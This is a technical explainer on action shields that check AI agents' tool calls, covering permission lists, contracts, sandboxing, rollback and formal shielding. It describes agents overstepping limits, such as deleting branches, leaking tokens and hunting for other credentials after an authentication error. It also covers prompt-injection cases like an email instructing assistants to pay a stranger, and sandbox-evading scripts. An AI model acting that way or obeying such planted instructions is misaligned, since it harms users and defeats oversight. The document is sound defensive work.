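# Action shields for tool-using AI agents: fixed permission lists and contextual authorisation of tool calls

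## What a shield is and what it protects against

An action shield is a component that sits between an AI agent and its tools and allows, changes or refuses each of the agent's actions before the action takes effect. The agent is a language model connected to software that can do things, such as a command shell, a mailbox or a payment service. A language model by itself only produces text. It can do damage when another program reads some of that text as an instruction and carries it out, and a shield works at that point.

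### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

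Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop in its developer documentation with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude first calls a shell to run the test suite. The software executes the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. Claude then asks to read the source file and the test file, and continues in this way with no human input between calls. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, one turn of the company's coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls.

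The model never touches the mailbox or the bank account. It writes a request, and the harness, which usually holds the passwords, does the touching. So there is a moment when the whole action exists in writing and nothing has happened yet. The shield does its work in that moment. If it refuses, the harness can hand the refusal back to the model in place of a result, and the loop carries on. (Engineers can put the check in the harness, in the tool or somewhere between them, and the choice of enforcement point has consequences of its own.)

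Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, take the tool invocation as their unit of analysis. They define it broadly, as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Reading matters here because an inbox is full of text written by strangers, and whatever the agent reads can influence its next call.

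A shield in this position also does not depend on which model is running. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness works with any model that offers the right interface, so a shield attached to such a harness can stay in place when the model changes. Changing the model changes the base policy, meaning whatever rule the agent follows in choosing its next call. The permission policy, which is the set of rules the shield enforces, can stay the same.

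### An assistant with five tools

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. An assistant works for one user and has these tools:

| Tool | What it does | Why a shield might care |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | returns the user's emails | brings strangers' text into the loop |
| list_transactions | returns recent payments on the user's account | exposes private data |
| send_email | sends a message to any address | carries data out, with no way to recall it |
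| send_money | pays a given amount to a given recipient | moves the user's money |
| run_command | runs a line of text in a shell on the user's machine | can do nearly anything, including much of what the other four do |

Suppose a user gives an agent two tasks on different days: "summarise my inbox" and "refund the person who sent me money last week". Both requests come from *Sapien*, in which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent permission system they built at Google. The refund requires a call to send_money, but the same call during the inbox summary would be theft, or at best a bad surprise.

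### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action from outside is much older than language models. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that someone with a legitimate account might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a specialist panel, recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations in the cells.

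Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism.

- It must be tamper proof. A program that can rewrite the check is under no check at all.
- It must always run. If some code escapes it, that code becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

People tend to drop the third requirement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, wanted the mechanism to be small enough that somebody could prove it correct. The panel had little faith in the alternative of hiring a "tiger team" to break in. Such a team could find a flaw, but if it failed, it would show only that the security of the system was unknown. In 1972 the panel knew of no team that had failed.

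The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, fell short of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, acting as a reference monitor of sorts. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. That broke the second requirement. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would break the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify. Anderson thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system also failed the first.

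Each of these failures has a counterpart in the five-tool assistant. The agent may be able to use run_command to edit the shield's configuration file. A strict check on send_email achieves little if a shell command can post the same text to a web server. And if the shield is itself a language model that judges each call, there is no small mechanism to prove correct. Tiffany and colleagues rule out the first two problems by assuming that nothing can bypass the harness or the check, and that every proposed call passes through it. This is reasonable in a research paper, but anyone who deploys a shield has to ensure that these assumptions hold.

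Anderson's design does not fully carry over to agents because its monitor looks up only what the user may do. The assistant's user may send money from her own account, so an agent acting with her credentials would pass that lookup whether it was refunding a friend or stealing from her. Surapani and colleagues connect this to the confused deputy problem in security engineering, in which an intermediary uses authority that the original requester may not legitimately have for the operation at hand. They would judge a call by whether the right person authorised this specific action for this task, not just by whether the agent holds a valid credential.

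### Why agents make dangerous calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on the permission checks in the company's coding agent, lists four causes.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to run migrations against a production database. In another case, an agent hit an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

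The second cause is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. The third cause is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or email, and the agent reads them and then acts for the attacker. The fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own.

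Anthropic wrote that it did not see this last cause in practice. The evidence since then is less clear. Tiffany and colleagues, whose paper appeared later in 2026, list agents that emptied inboxes, deleted production databases and attacked outside infrastructure. They also mention an agent that behaved inappropriately in pursuit of a benign goal. They put "misaligned" in quotation marks, which makes sense, because a bad action for a benign goal could just as well be classed as overeagerness. In another of their cases, a web-browsing agent met a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agent was being persistent or had misread the task.

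A shield can judge a tool call without knowing why the agent made it. Suppose the assistant is summarising a user's inbox and the harness receives a call to send £400 to one R. Vance. The agent may have found an unpaid invoice and tried to help by settling it, or it may have mistaken the live payment service for a test version. Vance may have written an email telling AI assistants to pay him before reading on, or the model may be moving money for some purpose of its own. The call and the user's loss are the same in each case, and the shield should refuse the call because she asked for a summary and authorised no payment.

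A shield does not need to determine why the agent attempted an action. This is an advantage because the most readily available evidence of the agent's motives is its own explanation, which may be wrong or designed to persuade. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input to its checking model so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's stored passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to do so. The checker can judge this action without the file because the user did not ask for her passwords to be sent anywhere.

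The causes still matter to whoever designs the shield. If prompt injection is possible, the designer has to be careful about which data the shield relies on, since an attacker may have written some of it. An agent that made an honest mistake will probably accept a refusal and try something sensible, whereas a hijacked one may keep looking for a way round. The cautious choice is to design for the worst case, as Tiffany and colleagues do when they assume that an adversary can force the agent to propose any tool call. This is called an arbitrary base policy, meaning that the designer assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. A defence that works under that assumption covers all four causes.

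Sapien does not protect against everything that can go wrong with an assistant. If the user asks the assistant to delete the wrong file, Sapien would not block the deletion, because it is within her request. If her request is vague, Sapien will derive broad permissions from it. Sapien also would not prevent an inbox summary from leaving out the one important email, because that involves no forbidden call.

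### Safety and liveness

That last case is an instance of a general limit, which computer science describes by distinguishing safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised it in the way later work relies on.

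Formally, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever), and a property is a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. A violation therefore happens at a definite step, and later steps cannot undo it. For the assistant, "no money leaves the account during the inbox summary" is a safety property, and the payment to Vance is the step that violates it.

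P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch of a run can be continued into a full run that satisfies P. "The user eventually gets her summary" is an example. Even after an hour of silence, the summary might still arrive, so no finite record can prove a violation.

Most things users want mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the refund task, the safety property is that money goes to nobody except last week's sender, and the liveness property is that the refund eventually goes through.

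A shield can enforce only the first half, safety properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed this fifteen years later for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on the steps so far. It must therefore reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it cannot allow a bad opening on the chance that later steps will make up for it. Any policy that meets both constraints is a safety property. Schneider's standard illustration is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where it blocks every send.

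For the assistant, the rule would forbid calling send_email after read_inbox. This would stop a hijacked agent from emailing the contents of the inbox to an attacker, but it would also stop the assistant from ever answering an email it had just read. Schneider recognised this problem. Making a rule stricter never breaks a safety property, and the strictest possible rule forbids every run. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties but never does anything good.

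Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement does not let a shield enforce it. "The summary arrives within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because a failure can be observed once ten minutes have passed, but a shield that can only refuse or alter calls cannot make the agent finish. Tiffany and colleagues therefore claim that their system, Sapien, provides safety but not liveness. If an injected instruction causes the agent to abandon its task, Sapien does not intervene because no forbidden call occurs.

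Anyone who builds or relies on a shield needs to know what it can guarantee about an untrusted agent when it controls only the agent's tool calls, and how much context its decisions need. A fixed permission list is the same for every task, so it must either include send_money, which leaves the inbox summary open to theft, or omit it, which makes the refund impossible. Contextual authorisation decides each call by the user's task, the arguments, the session history or the origin of the data, so it can allow send_money for the refund and block it during the inbox summary. But this requires inferring what the user authorised from an English sentence, and that inference can also be wrong.

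## Writing preconditions and postconditions for dangerous tools

A shield can enforce only what somebody has written down in a form that a program can check. The usual form comes from program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs do what they should. In 1969 Tony Hoare described pieces of code with triples:

{P} C {Q}

In programming, a contract for a command C consists of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. If P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. *ToolGate* (2026) applies contracts to agents by replacing C with a tool call. The precondition describes the state before the call, and the postcondition relates that state to the result the tool returns. For send_money, P might be "the account holds at least £50" and Q "the balance is £50 lower than before".

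Hoare wanted people to prove from the code that if a precondition P holds before it runs, a postcondition Q will hold afterwards. A shield uses a cruder method: it checks P when a call arrives, refuses the call if P is false, and checks Q after the call has run. This requires no proof about the tool's code, which is useful because the code often belongs to another company. But the shield may discover that Q is false only after the call has run.

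*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a precondition by its effect on a tool. D(i, s, s′) means that input i can take the tool from state s to state s′. Adding a precondition Pre produces a smaller tool, with the same inputs and code but only the transitions Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′). For example, if the precondition of send_email is that the recipient is the user herself, the agent can only use it to send her notes, whatever it has read in her inbox.

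A condition limits what a tool can do only if something enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades conditions as prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound. For example, "Never email strangers" is prompt-only if it is just a sentence in the model's instructions, code-checked if a program compares each recipient with a list, and capability-bound if the tool has no recipient field. Prompt-only conditions are weak even with good models. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's refund rules in its standing instructions. A simulated customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account that had not paid for the order, and the model tried to issue it.

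### A contract for send_email

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Priya the September invoice. A contract for that task could look like this:

| Part of the contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The to, cc and bcc fields together hold one address, and it is the address in Priya's contact record |
| Attachments | There is one file, and its hash (a fingerprint of its contents) matches the September invoice |
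| Body | Plain text under 2,000 characters, with no links, no remote images and nothing shaped like a password or card number |
| Number of messages | The harness has sent no other message for this task |
| Prior steps | The agent has looked up Priya's record and opened the invoice during this task, and both calls succeeded |
| Postcondition | The sent folder holds exactly one new message, it matches the call, and the mailbox's forwarding rules have not changed |

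A program can check the recipient, the attachment and the count by comparing values, provided the shield keeps the count itself rather than getting it from the agent. The condition on the body is much weaker. "Her operation is on Tuesday" contains no password or link, and no pattern will identify it as something Priya should not read. The recipient condition therefore provides most of the protection. If the message can go only to Priya, a bad body embarrasses the user in front of only one person, whom she knows.

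The limit on messages is the only condition that applies across multiple calls. Without it, an agent stuck in a loop could send Priya the same correct invoice four hundred times.

### Why code execution is the hard case

The arguments of a send_email call show its main effect, but a run_command call contains a program, or just the name of one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which is what a competent engineer would type. A project file called the Makefile determines what "clean" deletes. In one workspace that is the build folder, and in another it is the source code and the project's entire history. A shield that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

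Reading the Makefile as well would help here, but no procedure can work out the effects of every program from its text. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete invoice.pdf. We could add a final instruction that deletes invoice.pdf to any calculation. The resulting program would delete the file exactly when the calculation ends, so we could use the checker to determine whether any calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. A checker can still classify many programs correctly and refuse those it cannot classify, but it would then refuse much of developers' everyday work.

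The contract therefore has to constrain the command's effects, which it can do only if the command runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose limits the operating system enforces.

| Aspect | Condition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Command | It runs without administrator rights or stored passwords, and its text matches no pattern for recursive deletion or endless self-copying | Before the run |
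| Paths | It can write only in the task's working directory, and read only there and in a fixed set of system folders | Throughout |
| Network | It can reach no outside host | Throughout |
| Time limit | After 120 seconds the harness kills it and every process it started | Throughout |
| Postcondition | Only files in the build folder have changed, and no process is still running | After the run |

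Most of this follows the sandbox in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which uses standard Linux features to limit file and network access. The three middle conditions hold throughout the run, so they are neither preconditions nor postconditions. They are also capability-bound. For example, a script can try to contact a server, but it has no network to use. The pattern filter is needed because a command can stay inside its working directory and still destroy everything in it. The filter is weak ("make clean" would pass), so the postcondition has to catch the deleted source code.

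Wu and colleagues built Caper, which tests this kind of postcondition before the result becomes final. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the sealed-off copy of a system where the agent works. It runs the command with the network off, records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent. A separate language model reads the user's task and a short report of the effects, such as files changed, credentials read and connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

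To test this, the team hid harmful code in tools that a user innocently asked an agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the effects report, the same approving model let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so it was mostly refusing tasks because they looked risky. Asking it to predict the effects from the files reduced harm to 3.9% but did not change the share of safe twins it blocked, which suggests that to avoid blocking safe tasks, it needed to see what the command had done.

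These tasks suit Caper because the hidden harm always deletes or overwrites a file, which a file comparison readily detects. On SABER, an independent benchmark with 682 shell tasks and more varied harms, the harmful share fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best rival system. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper. Such an attacker could write a script that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there. That run would do no damage, because Caper keeps the same state it inspected, but the script could do harm when the user later runs it somewhere else.

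### Calls that nothing can undo

Caper can safely check the result after a call because discarding a container harms nobody. For an irreversible call, a postcondition can report an error but can't prevent it. If send_email delivers the invoice to the wrong Priya, the postcondition fails and the shield identifies the error, but the invoice is already in a stranger's inbox.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts a call as exactly restorable only if the full prior state was recorded, the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a sent email from the server can meet the first two conditions, but no backup can meet the third once the email has reached its recipient.

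A draft register of 536 tools sorts calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. It classes 115 of the tools as irreversible. People will disagree about these labels. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with only 75, moving 67 of the other 73 to a more severe class.

For a call that could do lasting damage, the designer has four remedies to choose from.

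| Remedy | When it is available | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run or simulation | The system can be copied or modelled faithfully | Outside servers and people, whose responses nobody can predict |
| Draft held for release | The effect can wait | Tasks whose next step needs the result at once |
| Snapshot with rollback | All effects stay in storage the shield controls | Disclosure, and work that others do after the snapshot |
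| Compensating action | A known second call offsets the first at a bounded cost | Whatever happened between the two calls |

Dry runs work well for files. *ShellVis* (2026) previews shell scripts on a layered file system that collects their changes without changing the original files. It cannot do the same for a request to an arbitrary web server, because the reply depends on the server. The fallback is to detect and quarantine the request.

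Holding a draft is usually the best choice for email. The send_email tool puts the message in an outbox, and the shield checks the finished message and holds it until a rule or a person releases it. *CoAgent* (2026) uses a similar delay when several agents work in parallel. It marks outgoing mail and payments as unrecoverable and refuses those calls until every agent ranked ahead of the caller has committed its work.

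Restoring a snapshot is fast. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, rolled back failed runs in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. But a rollback can also erase changes made by other writers. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the original. This erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the saved original, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

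A documented undo command may also fail to restore everything. In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, the usual way to undo a commit restored the files in tests but lost the markers of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. One label for "close tab" cannot cover all of these cases, because the result depends on both the browser and the type of editor.

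*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always return an agent's context to an earlier point by cutting off the end of the record, but the outside world is only partly reversible. If the harness returns the context to a point before a payment, the agent no longer has a record of that payment and may pay again. The rollback must therefore leave the shield's own count of payments unchanged.

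Compensating actions come from databases, where engineers call a chain of steps with matching counter-steps a saga. According to *POLAR* (2026), one agent system, SagaLLM, prepares the counter-steps when it plans the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Preparing them early matters because the harmful call may destroy what a counter-step needs. A deleted database can't be rebuilt without a copy of its contents, so CoAgent gives each tool a "prepare" phase that saves the contents first. Even a successful compensation doesn't undo every effect. If the assistant pays R. Vance £400 and Vance returns it on Friday, the balance is restored, but the user's rent payment may have bounced on Thursday.

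*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles the remainder by classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for any whose effects cannot be compensated. This seems right, because when a postcondition is checked too late to help, only the precondition can prevent the harm.

### Conditions on order

Some preconditions concern what the agent did earlier. For example, a customer-service agent should confirm who a customer is before it opens an order. If it skips that step, opening the order is wrong even though the call and its arguments are normal.

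Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce such rules. It keeps a trace, a list of every tool call so far with its inputs, output and relevant facts about the state at the time. Designers write rules over this trace using five predicates.

- Before(A, B): whenever the agent calls A, it must already have called B.
- After(A, B): whenever the agent calls A, it must call B at some later point.
- Seq(A, B): the run must contain a call to A followed by a call to B.
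- Forall(A): every call to A must meet a condition.
- Exists(A): at least one call to A must meet a condition.

Each predicate also takes conditions on arguments, and some can refer to earlier outputs or to the current state. In logical notation, with φ₁ and φ₂ for those conditions, Before means

∀t [ (call t is A and φ₁) ⇒ ∃t′ < t (call t′ is B and φ₂) ]

In the order example, A is get_order_details and B is find_user_id_by_email. The condition φ₂ requires that the lookup found a user, that the order exists and that it belongs to that user. Without the last requirement, an attacker could identify himself truthfully and then read somebody else's order.

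When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call. This check applies Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety violation at runtime. Agent-C runs it with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.

An After rule, such as "close every file you open", is a liveness requirement, so the test does not stop the agent before it tries to finish. If a file is still open at that point, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

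Agent-C can do this check while the model is still generating the call, provided it has access to the model's token probabilities. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and has the model write it again. Once the call is complete, Z3 tests it against the rules, and if it fails, the model backtracks to choosing a tool. Commercial providers do not expose enough information for this, so with their models Agent-C waits for the whole call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. Both versions enforce the same rules, but backtracking wastes fewer tokens. On retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, it discarded about 18 tokens per invocation and completed 42.1% of tasks, compared with 257 tokens and 36.5% for re-prompting.

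The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in five of the 17 adversarial retail tasks. With Agent-C, it did so in none, and no model broke a rule in any setting. Utility on ordinary retail tasks also rose with Agent-C, from 76.5% to 80.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for the open model Qwen3-32B. However, Qwen3-32B took longer, needing 480 seconds per ordinary task instead of 333.

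The perfect score is to be expected because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through complies with the written rules. A lower score would have pointed to a bug. The gain in utility is more interesting, but the metric counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. An unguarded agent that solves the customer's problem but skips the identity check scores zero, so the figures combine better problem-solving with better compliance.

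### Predicting the result of a call

Agent-C's rules concern the past and present. For some tools, the important condition concerns the state that the call will produce, which a shield can check in advance if it has a good simulator. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated power grid. For each proposed call, SiLR copies the simulator, applies the call to the copy and solves for the resulting power flows. It then compares the predicted state with the current one and either applies the call or asks the model for another. Each check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

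The grid in these tests starts with some lines already overloaded and needs several actions to recover. With the obvious precondition, "the resulting state must be safe", the shield blocks every first action because no single action clears every overload. It recovered the grid in 0 of 21 test episodes.

Relaxing the rule to "the total overload must not rise by more than a small margin" works better, but the total can fall while one line gets much worse. Suppose two lines each have an overload of 10. An action that changes these to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. SiLR therefore compares the lines one by one. It admits an action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than a small tolerance.

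No single score can replace this comparison. Suppose only line A is overloaded in one state, by 2, while lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9 in another. SiLR's exact rule forbids moving from the first state to the second because that overloads B, and forbids moving back because that makes A worse. But any single score must rank one state at least as good as the other, so a shield that follows the score will allow at least one of these moves.

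SiLR recovered the grid in all 21 episodes, while the best version of the total-based rule recovered it in 9. Those episodes cover only three starting points. Across all 24 starting points in the benchmark, the gap was smaller: SiLR recovered the grid 120 times out of 120, and the total-based rule 96 times. In a separate suite of 120 attacks that shifted overload onto one line, the total-based rule admitted 43 and SiLR admitted none.

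SiLR lets each overload grow by 5% per step, to allow for coarse controls. Eight admitted steps in a row could raise an overload by about 48%, and an attacker might try to use all eight. The guarantee that no new line becomes overloaded has no such tolerance, but it depends on the simulator matching the real system. In these experiments, a simulator also stood in for the real system, so the match was exact. A grid operator would have to show that the simulator matches the grid, and for an email there is no simulator of the recipient. SiLR also looks only one step ahead, so it can admit an action that leads to a dead end.

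### Where specifications go wrong

A shield enforces the contract as written, including its mistakes. One common mistake is to forget an argument, such as by restricting an email's "to" field but not its "bcc" field. In Waghmare and Sufi's own review, an AI assistant classed a browser search tool as having no effect and missed an option that writes the results to a file. It is safer to list the arguments a call may have and refuse any others, so that an option added in a later version is blocked by default.

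Another mistake is to test a name when the identity matters. Anyone can satisfy the condition "the recipient is called Priya" by changing a display name. In an example from the published rules for Agent-C, a shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule checks the original payment method against the order record, but for a gift card it checks only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", not whether the card exists or whose it is. The refund tool may check this itself, but the contract should not rely on that. Waghmare and Sufi warn of a similar problem in databases, where a query that begins with SELECT looks read-only but can call a function that changes data.

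Even a correct condition can hold when the shield checks it and stop holding before the call runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, the shield might confirm that an attachment is the September invoice, but another process could replace the file before the mail tool opens the same path to send it. The gap is longer between the agent reading a fact and acting on it, because the agent has to generate text before its next call.

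Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this wider gap in 66 multi-step office tasks, such as banking and calendar work, and judged that 56 could be vulnerable. Their most effective measure fused a checking call and the call that depends on it into one tool, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's plans. With all their defences combined, the share of executed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

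A gap of 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to change what the shield checked. Where the tool supports it, the better fix is to make the condition part of the action. The shield can give the mail tool the exact bytes it checked, so the tool doesn't have to open the file again. It can also instruct a payment service to pay only if the recipient's record is still the version the shield saw. Waghmare and Sufi used this technique when they reversed database changes. If someone else had altered the same row in the meantime, the reversal matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

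Agent-C avoids the problem by assuming that no other process modifies the tools' state. That may be fair for a test database, but a live shop has other customers and staff. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses contracts that separate what the agent guarantees from what the environment must supply, which at least lets a reviewer see such assumptions. The problem is harder on websites, where a page can change after the agent has planned its click. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers found exploitable gaps of this kind in ten open-source browser agents. The shield can read the page again just before the click, but it cannot stop the page from changing again unless the site accepts conditional requests.

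## Working out what a shield can guarantee for any agent

A shield can keep a system safe whatever policy the agent follows, provided that someone can describe the system with a small enough model and five conditions hold. The proof takes one paragraph and does not refer to the agent. Working out which calls to refuse is harder, because a call can be harmless when it runs and still make a later loss unavoidable. A shield that checks only the state right after each call, as the power-grid shield SiLR does, can let such a call through.

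The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wanted learners to explore freely without ever breaking a safety rule. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never fill up or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could be full three seconds later, before the valve is allowed to close. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve above 93 litres.

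### A deletion job

A tool-using agent can get into the same position. Suppose it can launch a clean-up job on a customer database. The job then runs on its own, and nobody can stop it. It deletes old records, and its last step uses a backup to restore any it should have kept. If the job finishes with no backup in place, those records are lost.

The job is either idle or running, and a backup either exists or doesn't. That makes four states, and "lost" is a fifth. In each round the job moves first: if it is running, it either finishes or carries on. Finishing with a backup leads to "idle, backup", and finishing without one leads to "lost". Then the agent makes one call, with these effects:

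| State | Launch the job | Make a backup | Remove the backup | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, no backup | Running, no backup | Idle, backup | No change | No change |
| Idle, backup | Running, backup | No change | Idle, no backup | No change |
| Running, backup | No change | No change | Running, no backup | No change |
| Running, no backup | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Making a backup during a run changes nothing because the copy would lack the records that the job has already deleted.

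### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues start with two finite machines. The first is a safety automaton, which reads each event and tracks whether the rule still holds. For the tank, it has to record how long ago the valve last moved. For the deletion job, it needs only the states "fine" and "lost".

The other machine is a conservative model of the environment, which lists what the environment might do in response to each action. It must include everything that can happen, but it may also include things that cannot, and it may omit anything that does not affect safety. The tank model includes water levels and flow rates but not the heater's energy use, even though the learner's only task is to save energy.

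Running the two machines side by side gives a two-player game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent, even when it is only a water tank, ensures that the shield is ready for the worst case. If the environment does something outside the model, the system wins by definition, so the shield's guarantee does not cover that case.

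The winning region W is the set of states from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. The standard way to compute it is to begin with all the safe states, W₀, and repeatedly strike out those from which the environment can force the system out of the set:

W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = { s ∈ Wₖ : for every environment move e there is a call a with δ(s, e, a) ∈ Wₖ }

Here δ(s, e, a) is the state that follows s after the move e and the call a. There are finitely many states, so eventually no more are removed, and those that remain form W. The tank's game has 602 states.

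For the deletion job, W₀ contains every state except "lost". The first pass removes "running, no backup", because the job may finish and no call can prevent the loss. The second pass removes nothing, because an idle system stays idle if the agent waits, and a running job with a backup either continues or finishes safely. So W consists of "idle, no backup", "idle, backup" and "running, backup".

The shield allows a call exactly when it leads to a state in W. It therefore blocks launching the job without a backup, and it blocks removing the backup during a run. Neither call destroys data, but both lead to "running, no backup".

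A check of only the next state would allow both calls, because "running, no backup" is not "lost". The job may finish in the following round, and the loss then happens without any call from the agent that the check could refuse.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that these conditions hold:

- **Start.** The system begins in a state in W.
- **Model.** The model includes everything the environment can do and gives the true effect of every call.
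- **Observation.** The shield has the correct current state, including the environment's latest move.
- **Coverage.** Every call passes through the shield, and only calls that lead to W take effect.
- **Safe call.** For every state in W and every environment move, at least one call leads to W.

Then the system never enters an unsafe state, whatever the base policy.

The proof is by induction on the rounds. The initial state s₀ is in W by the start condition. Now suppose that the state sₜ in round t is in W, and the environment makes some move e. At least one call leads back to W, so the shield always has something it can allow. Because the shield observes sₜ and e correctly and checks every call, the call a that takes effect satisfies δ(sₜ, e, a) ∈ W. Because the model is right, δ(sₜ, e, a) really is the next state, so sₜ₊₁ is in W. Hence every state of the run is in W, and W contains no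 unsafe states. ∎

The proof does not depend on how the agent chose a, so it holds even if the agent chose at random, followed an attacker's instructions or had read the shield's source code. Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shields correct in a similar way.

### What happens when a condition fails

If an engineer attaches the shield when a job is already running without a backup, the start condition fails. Even if the shield refuses every call from then on, the records may still be lost.

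The model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the storage service deletes old backups at night and nobody told the designer. The shield allows a launch with a backup in place, the service deletes the backup, and the job finishes without one. Adding the nightly deletion to the model restores the guarantee, but the shield must then refuse every launch. "Running, backup" is now a losing state too, because the backup can vanish at any time, so W shrinks to the two idle states. The tool becomes usable again only if someone changes the system itself, for example by locking backups during a run.

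Observation fails if the backup tool reports success after writing an empty file, because the shield then records a backup that doesn't exist. It can also fail when correct information arrives late. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested shields on simulated cars. A shield that is unsure of the state can still be safe if it allows only calls that lead to W from every state the system might be in. For example, if it can't tell whether a backup exists, it refuses the launch until the agent has made one.

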